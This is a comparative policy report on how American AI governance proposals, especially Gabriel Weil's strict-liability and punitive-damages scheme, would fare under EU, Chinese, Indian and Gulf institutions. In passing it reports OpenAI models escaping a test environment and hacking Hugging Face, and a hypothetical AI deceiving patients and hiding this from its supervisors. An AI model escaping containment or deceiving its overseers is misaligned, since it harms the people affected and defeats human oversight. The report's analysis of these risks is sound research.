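# American institutional assumptions in AI governance proposals, and how the proposals fare in the EU, China, India and the Gulf

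## What counts as an American institutional assumption

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, standards and agreements through which governments and companies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much recent work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and frontier developers, the companies or public bodies that train them. Researchers, legislators and companies have proposed licences for such models, outside audits, liability for harm, published safety plans, limits on chip exports and agreements to slow development. Most of the prominent proposals come from the United States and were written with American courts, agencies and companies in mind.

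For example, a law that forbids anyone to release a frontier model without a licence needs somebody to receive applications, test the models, refuse bad applications and defend the refusals in court. Without an agency to do this, the law would block either every release or none. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points out that licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing before release, and that both would take months or years to establish.

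The need for that agency is an institutional assumption, meaning a condition about courts, agencies, firms or markets that must hold for a proposal to work. The assumption is American when the institution comes from the United States, either as it exists now or as Congress could plausibly build it.

An institutional assumption can hold in one country and fail in the next, whereas a technical assumption holds or fails everywhere. For example, a rule that developers must test their models for dangerous abilities depends on the technical assumption that the tests detect those abilities, and a test that misses them will do so in any country. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction in assessing four American proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It defines technical feasibility as the availability of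 agreed engineering solutions, and institutional feasibility as the executive branch's capacity to develop a rule and carry it out. Watermarking, which hides a signature in AI output, has weak technical feasibility because experts dispute whether it works reliably for text. The problem with audits is institutional. When the paper was written, no federal agency had the position or the resources to audit AI systems, and relying on outside auditors meant trusting their independence and accuracy. A comparison between countries needs a wider definition of institutional feasibility, because many proposals depend as much on courts, employers and cloud companies as on the executive.

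### Five American proposals and what they take for granted

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the nearest thing to an inventory of such conditions. It covers five proposals with a US focus, each from a different kind of author.

| Proposal | Origin | Who would carry it out |
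|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk (October 2023) | A frontier developer | OpenAI's own teams, a safety board shared with Microsoft, outside testers |
| Zero Trust AI Governance (August 2023) | Three civil society groups | Federal agencies, Congress, outside auditors |
| Frontier AI Regulation (July 2023) | 24 scholars | Regulators with power to license, standard-setting experts, outside auditors |
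| SB 1047 (February 2024) | California legislature; the governor vetoed it | State attorney general, a state board, auditors, operators of computing clusters |
| Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks (April 2024) | Four US senators | A federal oversight body, sellers of computing power |

Narayanan and colleagues broke each proposal into parts by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They derived three further questions from how the parts fit together: which risks matter and who should have primary oversight, whether the people and bodies assigned tasks can do them, and whether the chosen tools would achieve the stated aim.

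The answers to the middle question bear most directly on institutions. Four of the five proposals assume a government with enough talent and capacity for technical work such as setting standards. Four assume an industry of outside auditors with the skill and access to examine AI systems. Four also assume that developers can turn general guidance from the authorities into practice. Most of the technical measures in the study, such as watermarking or monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power, had the support of only two or three proposals. The American authors therefore agreed much more about institutions than about tools.

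These counts show what the five proposals assume. The study was not designed to test whether the assumptions are true, and five proposals cannot represent a whole field. It does cite research that found auditors insufficiently independent and audit standards poorly scoped, which suggests that the second assumption was doubtful even in the United States.

An appendix to the study sorts assumptions into four types: factual (the state of the world), capacity (expertise and resources), mechanism (whether a technique works) and normative (values). Most institutional assumptions would fall under capacity, but only loosely. Capacity covers whether a body has the people and money for its task, whereas a reader in Riyadh or Delhi must first ask whether the body exists and what the law lets it do. None of the study's shared assumptions concerns the courts, although SB 1047 relied on California's attorney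 general to bring civil suits. In the United States, nobody needs to ask whether a court would hear such a case. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals lack many international perspectives because their authors mostly live and work in the United States.

### The American features behind the proposals

Congress and the fifty state legislatures both make law. By July 2025, legislators in every state had introduced AI bills, and 38 states had adopted or enacted around 100 measures, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in *Who Can Change Course?* (2026). Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI* explains that preemption comes from laws passed by Congress or from binding rules that an agency issues on clear authority from Congress. A president cannot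 override state law alone. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws did not itself override any of them. The order led to a Justice Department task force instructed to challenge those laws in court.

Congress could go further. A bipartisan House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have suspended state AI laws for three years. The dispute continued in late November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had opposed every federal attempt to override them since the previous December. A proposal that stalls in Congress can still pass in a state legislature such as California's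 or New York's, and California's rules reach many of the leading developers because those companies are headquartered there.

Civil juries are the most distinctively American of the features. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury trial in most federal lawsuits for money, and most state constitutions contain a similar right. Ordinary citizens therefore often decide whether a company is liable for harm, meaning that it must pay for it, and how much it owes. The injured person usually has to prove negligence, which is carelessness that caused the harm, but under strict liability the company pays without proof of carelessness. In many states a jury can also award punitive damages, which is money beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. A company facing a jury can't use a statute to work out how much it will probably owe, and proposals that use the threat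 of lawsuits to make developers careful rely partly on that uncertainty. The EU, China, India and the Gulf states don't routinely use civil juries.

American agencies have only the powers that statutes give them. Where Congress allows it, an agency may write detailed, binding rules (rulemaking). The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the steps, and a company harmed by a rule can ask a federal court to strike it down. Proposals for an AI regulator often included a board whose members the president could not dismiss at will. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in Trump v. Slaughter, that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. The ruling probably applies to most similar commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*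 (2026), though on the same day the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Congress can still abolish or reorganise agencies, fix their procedures and require a minimum number of members before a commission acts. An American proposal written before 2026 may therefore rely on an institution that the United States no longer has.

Private companies own the leading American developers and most of the data centres that train their models. *Who Can Change Course?* cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index of \$285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and 59 notable models from US institutions. The government deals with these firms from outside, through rules, contracts, lawsuits and requests. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover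 Institution, the order expressly ruled out being read as authority for compulsory licensing. Duties to report, keep records or identify customers all assume that the state and the firm are separate, so they make less sense where the state owns the firm.

### Lawmakers, courts and developers elsewhere

A government can most easily control training when the developer is based within its borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China. It counts a jurisdiction as having a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least 10^26 operations by July 30, 2026, using the threshold in SB 53, a 2025 California statute. Based on outside estimates of training compute, the computing power used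 to make a model, no company in the EU, India or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) met the test. Such estimates can be wrong, compute is only a rough measure of ability, and a single large training run could change the result.

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the elected Parliament and a Council of ministers from the 27 member governments amend and adopt them. A regulation such as the AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state, although national authorities do much of the enforcing. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg can annul EU measures, while national courts hear most claims for damages. Judicial independence is secure at EU level but varies among member states. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that Poland's disciplinary system for judges broke EU law. The best-known European developer, France's Mistral AI, falls below the threshold that Schwab and colleagues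 use. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, so a European company can face the Act's stricter duties without counting as a frontier developer.

China's National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes. The State Council (the cabinet) issues regulations, and ministries and the Cyberspace Administration write more detailed measures. The Communist Party directs all of them. Much of the law on AI has come from the lower levels. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, an annual review by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, treats the Generative AI Measures of 2023 as the backbone of the system, with AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law following only in January 2026. Chinese courts answer to the people's congresses and work under Party leadership. A company can sue an agency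 over a particular decision, but no court can strike down a statute. Unlike the EU, India and the UAE, China does have frontier developers.

India's Parliament and state legislatures make statutes, and ministries issue binding rules under them. India has no general AI statute. The Takshashila Institution reports that the government has preferred voluntary guidelines and existing regulators in fields such as finance and health. The government has, however, amended its internet rules to require labels on AI-generated material. The higher courts are independent and unusually strong. They can strike down statutes and constitutional amendments that damage what judges call the constitution's basic structure, and senior judges have the main say in choosing new judges. In that respect, India's legal system is closer to America's than China's is. India has no frontier developer by the measure Schwab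 and colleagues use.

In the Gulf, rulers and their cabinets make law. Saudi Arabia's king issues statutes by royal decree after an appointed council has considered them. In the UAE, the rulers of the seven emirates hold the highest federal authority, and the national assembly mainly advises. The head of state appoints senior judges in both countries, so courts there have much less independence from the government than American or Indian ones, although Dubai and Abu Dhabi also run separate English-language commercial courts in their financial zones. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) studied the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council, using evidence up to January 2025, and found "soft regulation", meaning national strategies and ethical principles in place of binding rules. Schwab and colleagues found that the UAE has no frontier developer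 by the compute test, but they did not include Saudi Arabia.

### The four-way test

The test compares institutions by the job they do, because a search for exact copies of American institutions would find few and would miss foreign bodies that do similar work under other names. This is a recurring difficulty in research on legal transplants, the rules that one country copies from another. For each proposal, the first step is to describe what the American institution does without mentioning any American body. The second is to determine whether, in the other jurisdiction, the institution is present, replaced by a substitute (a different institution that does the same job), stronger, or missing.

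One condition is that frontier developers have their offices, staff and assets inside the country, so that its law can reach the people who decide how to train a model. China meets this condition, and the state has a stronger hold on companies there than in the United States. The Takshashila Institution describes firm leverage over large platforms through penalties, government purchasing and cybersecurity reviews. The EU does not meet the condition, but the size of its market is a substitute, because a foreign developer that wants European customers has to accept European duties. India and the UAE could in principle use their markets in the same way, but so far they have not done so for the training of models. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they mapped places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Where duties exist, they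 mostly fall on companies that use or distribute AI. India and the UAE therefore both lack an institution that reaches the developer.

"Stronger" refers to a government's power, and more power does not always make a proposal work better. A government that can order a company to stop training can also order it to resume, or exempt a favoured firm, and a weak court will not prevent this. An American proposal may have relied on courts to prevent such abuses as much as on the government's power to order a stop.

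The word "present" also needs defining, because a statute can create a body that barely functions. *Who Can Change Course?* distinguishes a mandate, which shows which institution is responsible, from a record of decisions, which shows how it operates. The AI Act requires every EU member state to designate a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and a market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. In its review of 2025, the Takshashila Institution found that only three states had designated both. An authority required by the Act counts as missing until a government names and staffs it.

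## Punitive damages for AI developers

Tort law lets people sue whoever injured them, even if the two sides had no contract. In the United States it already covers at least some of the harm AI systems do, and the best-known AI bills relied on it for enforcement. For those reasons, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's default way of governing frontier development. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants to make it the main one.

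Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary damages give AI developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. A company ordered to pay for a million deaths would go bankrupt after paying a small part of the damages, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, a disaster ten times bigger costs it nothing more.

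### Strict liability, insurance and near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Harvard Law School's notice for a February 2026 talk by Weil, lists the scheme's parts as strict liability, liability insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

Strict liability would replace negligence as the test. Today an injured person must usually identify a reasonable precaution that the developer neglected and show that it would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a company that runs all the standard tests before releasing a model. If somebody then bypasses the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam, the company will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Courts also don't ask whether releasing such a model was reasonable at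 all, just as they don't ask after a car crash whether the driver's trip was worth the risk. American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants courts or legislatures to add frontier AI to the list. Courts may resist, because judges seldom extend the list and usually don't apply it to makers of dangerous objects once they have sold them, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

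Compulsory insurance would give insurers, who are more cautious than developers, a say in whether a model is released. A developer would need a policy before deploying a potentially dangerous model, and the required cover would rise with the model's capacity for harm. If no insurer offered an affordable price, and investors would not put up the money instead, the developer could not release the model. An executive who sincerely believes that a model is safe may ignore the risk of a distant lawsuit, but would still have to pay the premium this year.

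Punitive damages would address uninsurable harm. Courts would add them when a system causes a survivable accident in a way that suggests a catastrophe was possible. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that deceives patients into joining a risky drug trial and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred patients suffer \$100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that the deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing \$1 trillion, an expected loss of \$2 billion. Dividing that sum among the patients gives each \$20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

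### A worked example

Weil's drug trial example doesn't adjust the award for the chance that no accident happens. A developer that must pay \$2 billion only if there is an accident will expect, before deployment, to pay much less, because the accident may never happen. To make the developer account for the whole risk, the award has to be larger when an accident is less likely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes the fuller method as spreading the expected cost of catastrophe across the survivable cases.

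Take an invented deployment with two risks.

| Event | Chance | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable accident | 1 in 100 | \$50 million | \$0.5 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | \$10 trillion | \$10 million |

With ordinary damages, the developer expects to pay 1% of \$50 million, or \$0.5 million. It ignores the catastrophe because it could never pay for it. The scheme has to add \$10 million of expected liability but can collect it only if the accident happens, which has a 1% chance. The punitive award must therefore be \$10 million divided by 0.01, or \$1 billion. The developer now expects to pay 1% of \$1.05 billion, or \$10.5 million, which equals the expected harm from both risks.

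The difference affects which precautions a developer takes. Suppose a precaution costs \$3 million and halves both risks. With ordinary damages it saves the developer \$0.25 million, so a company that counts only its own costs will skip it. With the punitive award it saves \$5.25 million, so the company will pay for it.

The case is harder when a precaution prevents the accident but not the catastrophe. If juries continued to award \$1 billion, a developer could save millions by removing the visible failures without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil would therefore attach the largest punitive awards to accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. A jury would then have to judge which precautions reduce both risks and estimate the two probabilities.

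The scheme also depends on there being many survivable accidents, or warning shots, for every catastrophe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with ten they can cover only ten times that sum. The invented deployment has 10,000 accidents for every catastrophe, which is why \$1 billion is enough. If the chance of an accident fell to one in 100,000, the award would have to be \$1 trillion, which no developer could pay. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce few warning shots, so the scheme would give developers the weakest incentive to avoid one of the failures that Weil most wants to prevent.

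Some warning shots do occur. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its most advanced models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, according to Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026). The models are known to have stolen only the answers to a test of hacking skill, which was fairly harmless. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

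### What insurers can carry

Weil told AXRP that liability policies usually cover at most about \$10 billion, although his own paper had put the most that could be insured at \$1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let a developer raise it if it showed that it could buy more cover. The \$1.05 billion bill in the example would fit within existing limits. But California and New York do not let insurers pay a policyholder's punitive damages, because the punishment is meant to fall on the wrongdoer. A legislature that wanted insurers to price catastrophes would have to change that rule.

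Insurers have begun to sell liability products designed for AI, and *Acting with AI* (2026) cites the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB as examples. But the market may not supply catastrophe cover on its own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), whose author works for an AI insurance company, favours a legal mandate and a specialised insurer.

A rival model comes from nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes American reactor operators buy insurance and caps what they owe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for frontier developers, with strict liability that falls on the developer alone, up to a cap set well above what the developer could pay from its own funds. The cap makes the risk insurable and keeps premiums affordable. Weil objects that a cap suits a law meant to compensate victims but not one meant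 to prevent disasters, because the public bears any losses above the cap. He adds that engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. It objects to Weil's punitive damages mainly because they send a noisy signal. A premium can reflect particular precautions, whereas a jury's award arrives years later and may reflect much else. This objection has force, but setting accurate premiums requires the same estimate of catastrophic risk that a jury would need. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, raises a different concern in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026). He argues that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring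 against injury so much that it harms the people it is supposed to protect.

### The constitutional limit

The punitive award is 20 times the compensation in the example and 200 times in Weil's drug trial. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an award of \$145 million in punitive damages on \$1 million of compensation against an insurer for its treatment of a couple after a car accident. The Court held that the award violated the Due Process Clause, which protects people and companies from arbitrary punishment. It declined to set a maximum ratio but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would survive, and that the limit may be one to one where compensation is substantial.

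With a nine-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, the hypothetical developer would face a punitive award of \$450 million and a total expected liability of \$5 million. At one to one, its total expected liability would be \$1 million, less than a tenth of the expected harm.

The Court left some room for higher ratios where a very bad act causes only a small economic loss, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face might qualify. It also compares the award with both actual and potential harm. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg cited a 1993 award of 526 times the compensation. The Court had upheld it partly because the plaintiffs could have lost much more, and the award was only about ten times that potential loss.

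The potential loss in that case, however, was the plaintiffs' own, whereas Weil's award charges for harm that other people might have suffered. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a court may not decide other people's hypothetical claims while punishing a defendant, and in 2007 it held that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit. In *State Farm*, the Court also gave little weight to the Utah court's argument that the insurer would be punished in only one out of 50,000 cases. Weil reasons the same way when dividing by the chance of an accident. The theory behind the award is therefore as much of an obstacle as its size.

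Weil acknowledges both the due process problem and the rule that a defendant must have acted with malice or recklessness. State courts or legislatures could drop that rule, but they cannot change the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution. A legislature could perhaps collect the same money as a fee on risky deployments, but it would then need an agency to estimate the risk of each one, and avoiding reliance on an agency was a large part of the case for using courts.

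### What such a lawsuit needs

Punitive damages also depend on American procedures that Weil's US readers can take for granted. An injured person needs a lawyer willing to sue one of the world's richest companies. American lawyers often work for a contingency fee, which is a share of the award, commonly about a third, owed only if the case succeeds. Each side normally pays its own legal costs, so a plaintiff who loses does not have to pay the developer's.

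Plaintiffs also need evidence, which they can get through discovery, the pre-trial process in which each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. A jury asked to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would probably rely on the developer's own test results and emails. Class actions matter when the loss is spread across many people. If the \$50 million accident consisted of 50,000 losses of \$1,000, hardly anyone would sue alone, but one lawyer could bring all the claims together.

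The jury then sets the amount. Weil expects the two sides' experts to disagree about the risk, and doesn't think the jury has to get the amount exactly right. Developers respond to the award they expect, so errors matter less if juries are as likely to go too low as too high. This is plausible for companies that face many suits, but a developer that expects one enormous case in its lifetime can't rely on errors averaging out.

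Recent American bills contain many of these provisions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model strict liability bill that allows private suits and class actions and bans contract clauses that force disputes into private arbitration. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) describes a New York bill that would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using them. It was in committee in January 2026. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, a 2025 bill in that state, which Weil supported, would also protect non-users but would excuse a developer whose system met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same task. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act also has a liability clause.

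### The European Union

In 1985 the EU adopted a directive on strict liability for defective products, following a doctrine that American courts had developed in the 1960s. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes the directive's aim as a fair balance between consumers and producers. The EU did not adopt American litigation procedure along with the doctrine, so national judges still decided the cases, losers usually paid the winner's costs, and claimants had little power to demand internal documents.

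The directive did not lead to American-style litigation. The Commission's 2018 evaluation found 798 claims between 2000 and 2016. That figure omits many settlements and unpublished judgments, but American federal courts receive tens of thousands of product liability suits in a typical year. The gap is partly due to procedure, and partly to public health care and social insurance, which mean that fewer European victims need to sue to pay their medical bills. Still, the comparison suggests that changing the standard of liability does little by itself to make companies fear a lawsuit.

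The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and provides substitutes for some American legal mechanisms. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the developer. If the developer doesn't hand it over, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Developers can rebut these presumptions, but neither contracts nor national laws can cap what they owe an injured person.

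Collective claims are becoming easier to bring too. In a slide presentation, BVMed (2026), the association of German medical technology companies, warned its members to expect many more mass claims because of new collective procedures and outside investors who fund lawsuits. BVMed speaks for likely defendants and has reason to stress the danger, but the new procedures and the investors do exist.

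But the directive provides only compensation. In the example, a European court could award \$50 million, and the developer's expected liability would stay at \$0.5 million. Member states may not write stricter rules within the directive's scope, so France or Germany could not add a punitive award. A developer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence may matter a great deal for frontier models, because developers often can't explain the models' behaviour.

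The Hugging Face incident shows other gaps in the directive. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for work. If an AI agent damaged a company's servers, the company would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. A developer is also not liable under the directive for a product it never put on the market or into service, which would probably include a model that escaped during testing.

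The proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but it would not have introduced punitive damages. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new liability rules in October 2026, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of Parliament saw the recent incidents as evidence of a gap in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

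### China

Article 1207 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, allows punitive damages when a producer knows that a product is defective, sells it anyway, and causes death or serious injury to health. The consumer protection law limits them to twice the loss. In the example, that would allow up to \$100 million on top of compensation if the developer knew of the defect. A developer that took a one-in-a-million risk without knowing of any particular flaw would owe compensation at most.

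Strict product liability may not cover AI chatbots, because it applies only to products. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot as a service, asked whether its provider had been at fault, and ruled against a user who had received false information about a university.

The 2008 melamine scandal shows how China's system can handle a mass injury. Dairy suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to milk to make it appear higher in protein. Six infants died and nearly 300,000 fell ill. Officials pressured lawyers who offered to help the families, and courts at first declined to accept the suits. The government instead organised a compensation plan, for which 22 dairy companies paid about 1.1 billion yuan (roughly \$160 million). Most families accepted the plan's payments of 200,000 yuan for a death, 30,000 for a serious illness and 2,000 for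 a milder one.

Officials had fixed the compensation for each injury, so these companies faced no threat of an unpredictable jury award. The state deterred in other ways. Courts sentenced the chairwoman of Sanlu, the dairy company at the centre of the scandal, to life in prison, and two men who had produced or sold contaminated milk were executed. Sanlu itself went bankrupt. Criminal punishment can frighten executives more than damages do, so in that respect China's substitute may be stronger than the American original. However, prosecutors decide when to use it, whereas Weil's scheme gives that decision to victims and their lawyers. An injured family in China cannot start a prosecution against a company that the government wants to protect.

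### India

Indian law on dangerous industries is closer to Weil's idea than the law of the other three jurisdictions. In December 1985 oleum gas leaked from a factory in Delhi, and a year later the Supreme Court decided *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*. The Court created absolute liability, under which a company engaged in a hazardous activity must pay for any resulting harm and cannot use any of the traditional defences, such as an act of God or sabotage by a stranger. It added that larger and wealthier companies should pay more, so that the compensation deters them.

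The Mehta rule could support a \$1 billion award in the example, but an Indian court would base it on the developer's ability to pay, whereas Weil would base it on the catastrophe the developer risked. A wealthy, careful developer might therefore owe more than a small, reckless one. No Indian court has settled whether releasing an AI model is a hazardous activity in this sense. Claimants could also use the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, which provides for product liability and lets consumer commissions award punitive damages.

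Bhopal is the main reason for caution about these rules. In December 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the city and injured hundreds of thousands. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. American lawyers flew in and signed up victims. India's Parliament then gave the government the sole right to represent them, and the government sued in New York. It argued that Indian courts were not equipped for such a case, while Union Carbide defended their quality. The American judge sent the case to India in 1986.

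India had demanded more than \$3 billion from Union Carbide. In 1989 its Supreme Court approved a settlement of \$470 million, less than \$1,000 for each person who eventually received compensation. The Court had announced absolute liability in the Mehta case more than two years earlier, but because of the settlement, no judge ever applied it to Union Carbide. In 2023 the Court refused the government's request to reopen the settlement. India therefore had a stricter rule than any in Weil's proposal but lacked the institutions to make the company fear it. Indian advocates still cannot charge contingency fees, and a large civil case can take decades.

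In response to Bhopal, India's Parliament passed a law in 1991 requiring companies that handle hazardous substances to insure against accidents and pay victims without proof of fault. The payment for a death was only 25,000 rupees, enough for emergency relief but far too little to influence a company's decisions.

India's nuclear liability law of 2010 went further, letting an operator that had paid for an accident recover the money from a supplier of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers objected because other countries place liability on the operator alone, and American and French companies built no reactors in India under the law. High costs and the companies' own financial troubles also held the projects back. In December 2025 Parliament replaced the law with one that dropped this right and left suppliers liable mainly where their contracts provide for it. An Indian business that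 deploys an American model is in much the same position as the nuclear operator. India could make the foreign developer pay for a defective model, but if developers responded by withholding their best models, the government would face the same pressure to weaken the rule.

### The Gulf

Gulf courts measure damages by the victim's loss. The UAE's civil code of 1985, which a new code replaced in 2026, made people liable for harm they caused directly, even without proof of fault. It also placed a special duty on anyone in control of machinery or dangerous things. Saudi Arabia's Civil Transactions Law of 2023 generally requires fault and aims to restore victims to their position before the injury. Neither the 1985 code nor the Saudi law gave courts a general power to award punitive damages.

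Compensation may also be lower in the Gulf. For a death, Gulf courts often begin with blood money, a fixed payment under Islamic law that the UAE has set at 200,000 dirhams, or about \$54,000. An accident for which an American jury would award \$50 million in compensation could lead to a far smaller award in Abu Dhabi, and punitive damages set as a multiple of that award would be smaller as well.

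The financial zones are an exception. The Dubai International Financial Centre's damages statute lets its courts award up to three times the actual loss for deliberate and particularly egregious conduct. Abu Dhabi Global Market applies English common law directly, including its narrow form of punitive damages, which mainly punishes abuse of official power and wrongs calculated to make a profit. But these courts serve businesses and hear only disputes that are connected to their zone or that the parties have agreed to bring there. A stranger injured by an AI system elsewhere in the country usually meets neither condition.

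State ownership is a further difficulty. Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, so any damages it had to pay would come from the state. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that liability has little influence on governments, because officials respond more to politics than to costs, and that many governments are immune from suit anyway.

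The next table applies these rules to the invented deployment. It assumes that victims win, prove the full \$50 million and, where the law requires it, prove knowing or egregious conduct.

| Legal setting | Largest total award | Developer's expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| US, as Weil proposes | \$1.05 billion | \$10.5 million |
| US, at nine to one | \$500 million | \$5 million |
| US, at one to one | \$100 million | \$1 million |
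| EU | \$50 million | \$0.5 million |
| China | \$150 million | \$1.5 million |
| India, under the Mehta rule | No fixed limit | Depends on the court |
| Dubai's financial zone | \$150 million | \$1.5 million |
| Other Gulf courts | \$50 million or less | \$0.5 million or less |

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Weil's most detailed critics also favour suing developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They want it to fill the gap until Congress creates a regulator, and to support the regulator afterwards. Lawsuits adapt to new facts and punish safety violations that inspectors miss, and many separate courts are harder for an industry to capture than one agency. In one of the three scenarios in their 2024 article, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines.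 The Hugging Face incident also began in a test, but in that case the models themselves escaped.

Critics of relying on lawsuits argue that a victim of online theft may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Most cases settle, so judges produce few precedents, and a single case can take years. The critics also argue that the developers who most underestimate their own risk will be the least deterred and the quickest to release. Negligence law may even discourage a company from studying its model's dangers, because the study could become evidence against it.

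Weil accepts several of these points and proposes legislation to address them. A statute could establish strict liability and punitive damages before the first disaster, and compulsory insurance would restrain developers who underestimate the risk. Under strict liability, courts would also not have to decide the technical question of what counts as reasonable care. His main argument is that regulators have to decide in advance which precautions are worth their cost, although developers understand the technology better, while a jury decides after a failure has revealed something about the risk. Regulation can make companies adopt known safety practices, but he argues that only the prospect of paying for every harm gives them a reason to discover new ones.

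Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether accidents will happen early and often enough to teach juries and frighten developers. If they do, Weil's method uses information that no regulator has in advance. Weil acknowledges that only rules imposed beforehand can help if the first serious failure is also the catastrophe, and would consider requiring approval before release if smaller accidents turned out to be unlikely to come first.

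Both sides start from American institutions. Van der Merwe and colleagues recommend tort law as a stopgap because Congress may not act, and they value its independence, which comes from the fifty states having their own courts. Regulation came first in the EU, where the AI Act's regulator began work before the new product liability rules applied. In China one party directs both the regulators and the courts, so lawsuits add little protection against an agency that favours the industry. India has independent courts, but the Bhopal case showed how easily the government could take the victims' place as plaintiff.

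### Developers who move abroad

A developer facing a \$1 billion award could move to a country with weaker rules, and Weil concedes that strong liability in one country may push AI development abroad in this way. The developer would still owe damages to people it injured in the stricter country, but they might collect little if it kept few assets there. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments. He names the United States and China as the most important pair, but admits that such a treaty may not be feasible.

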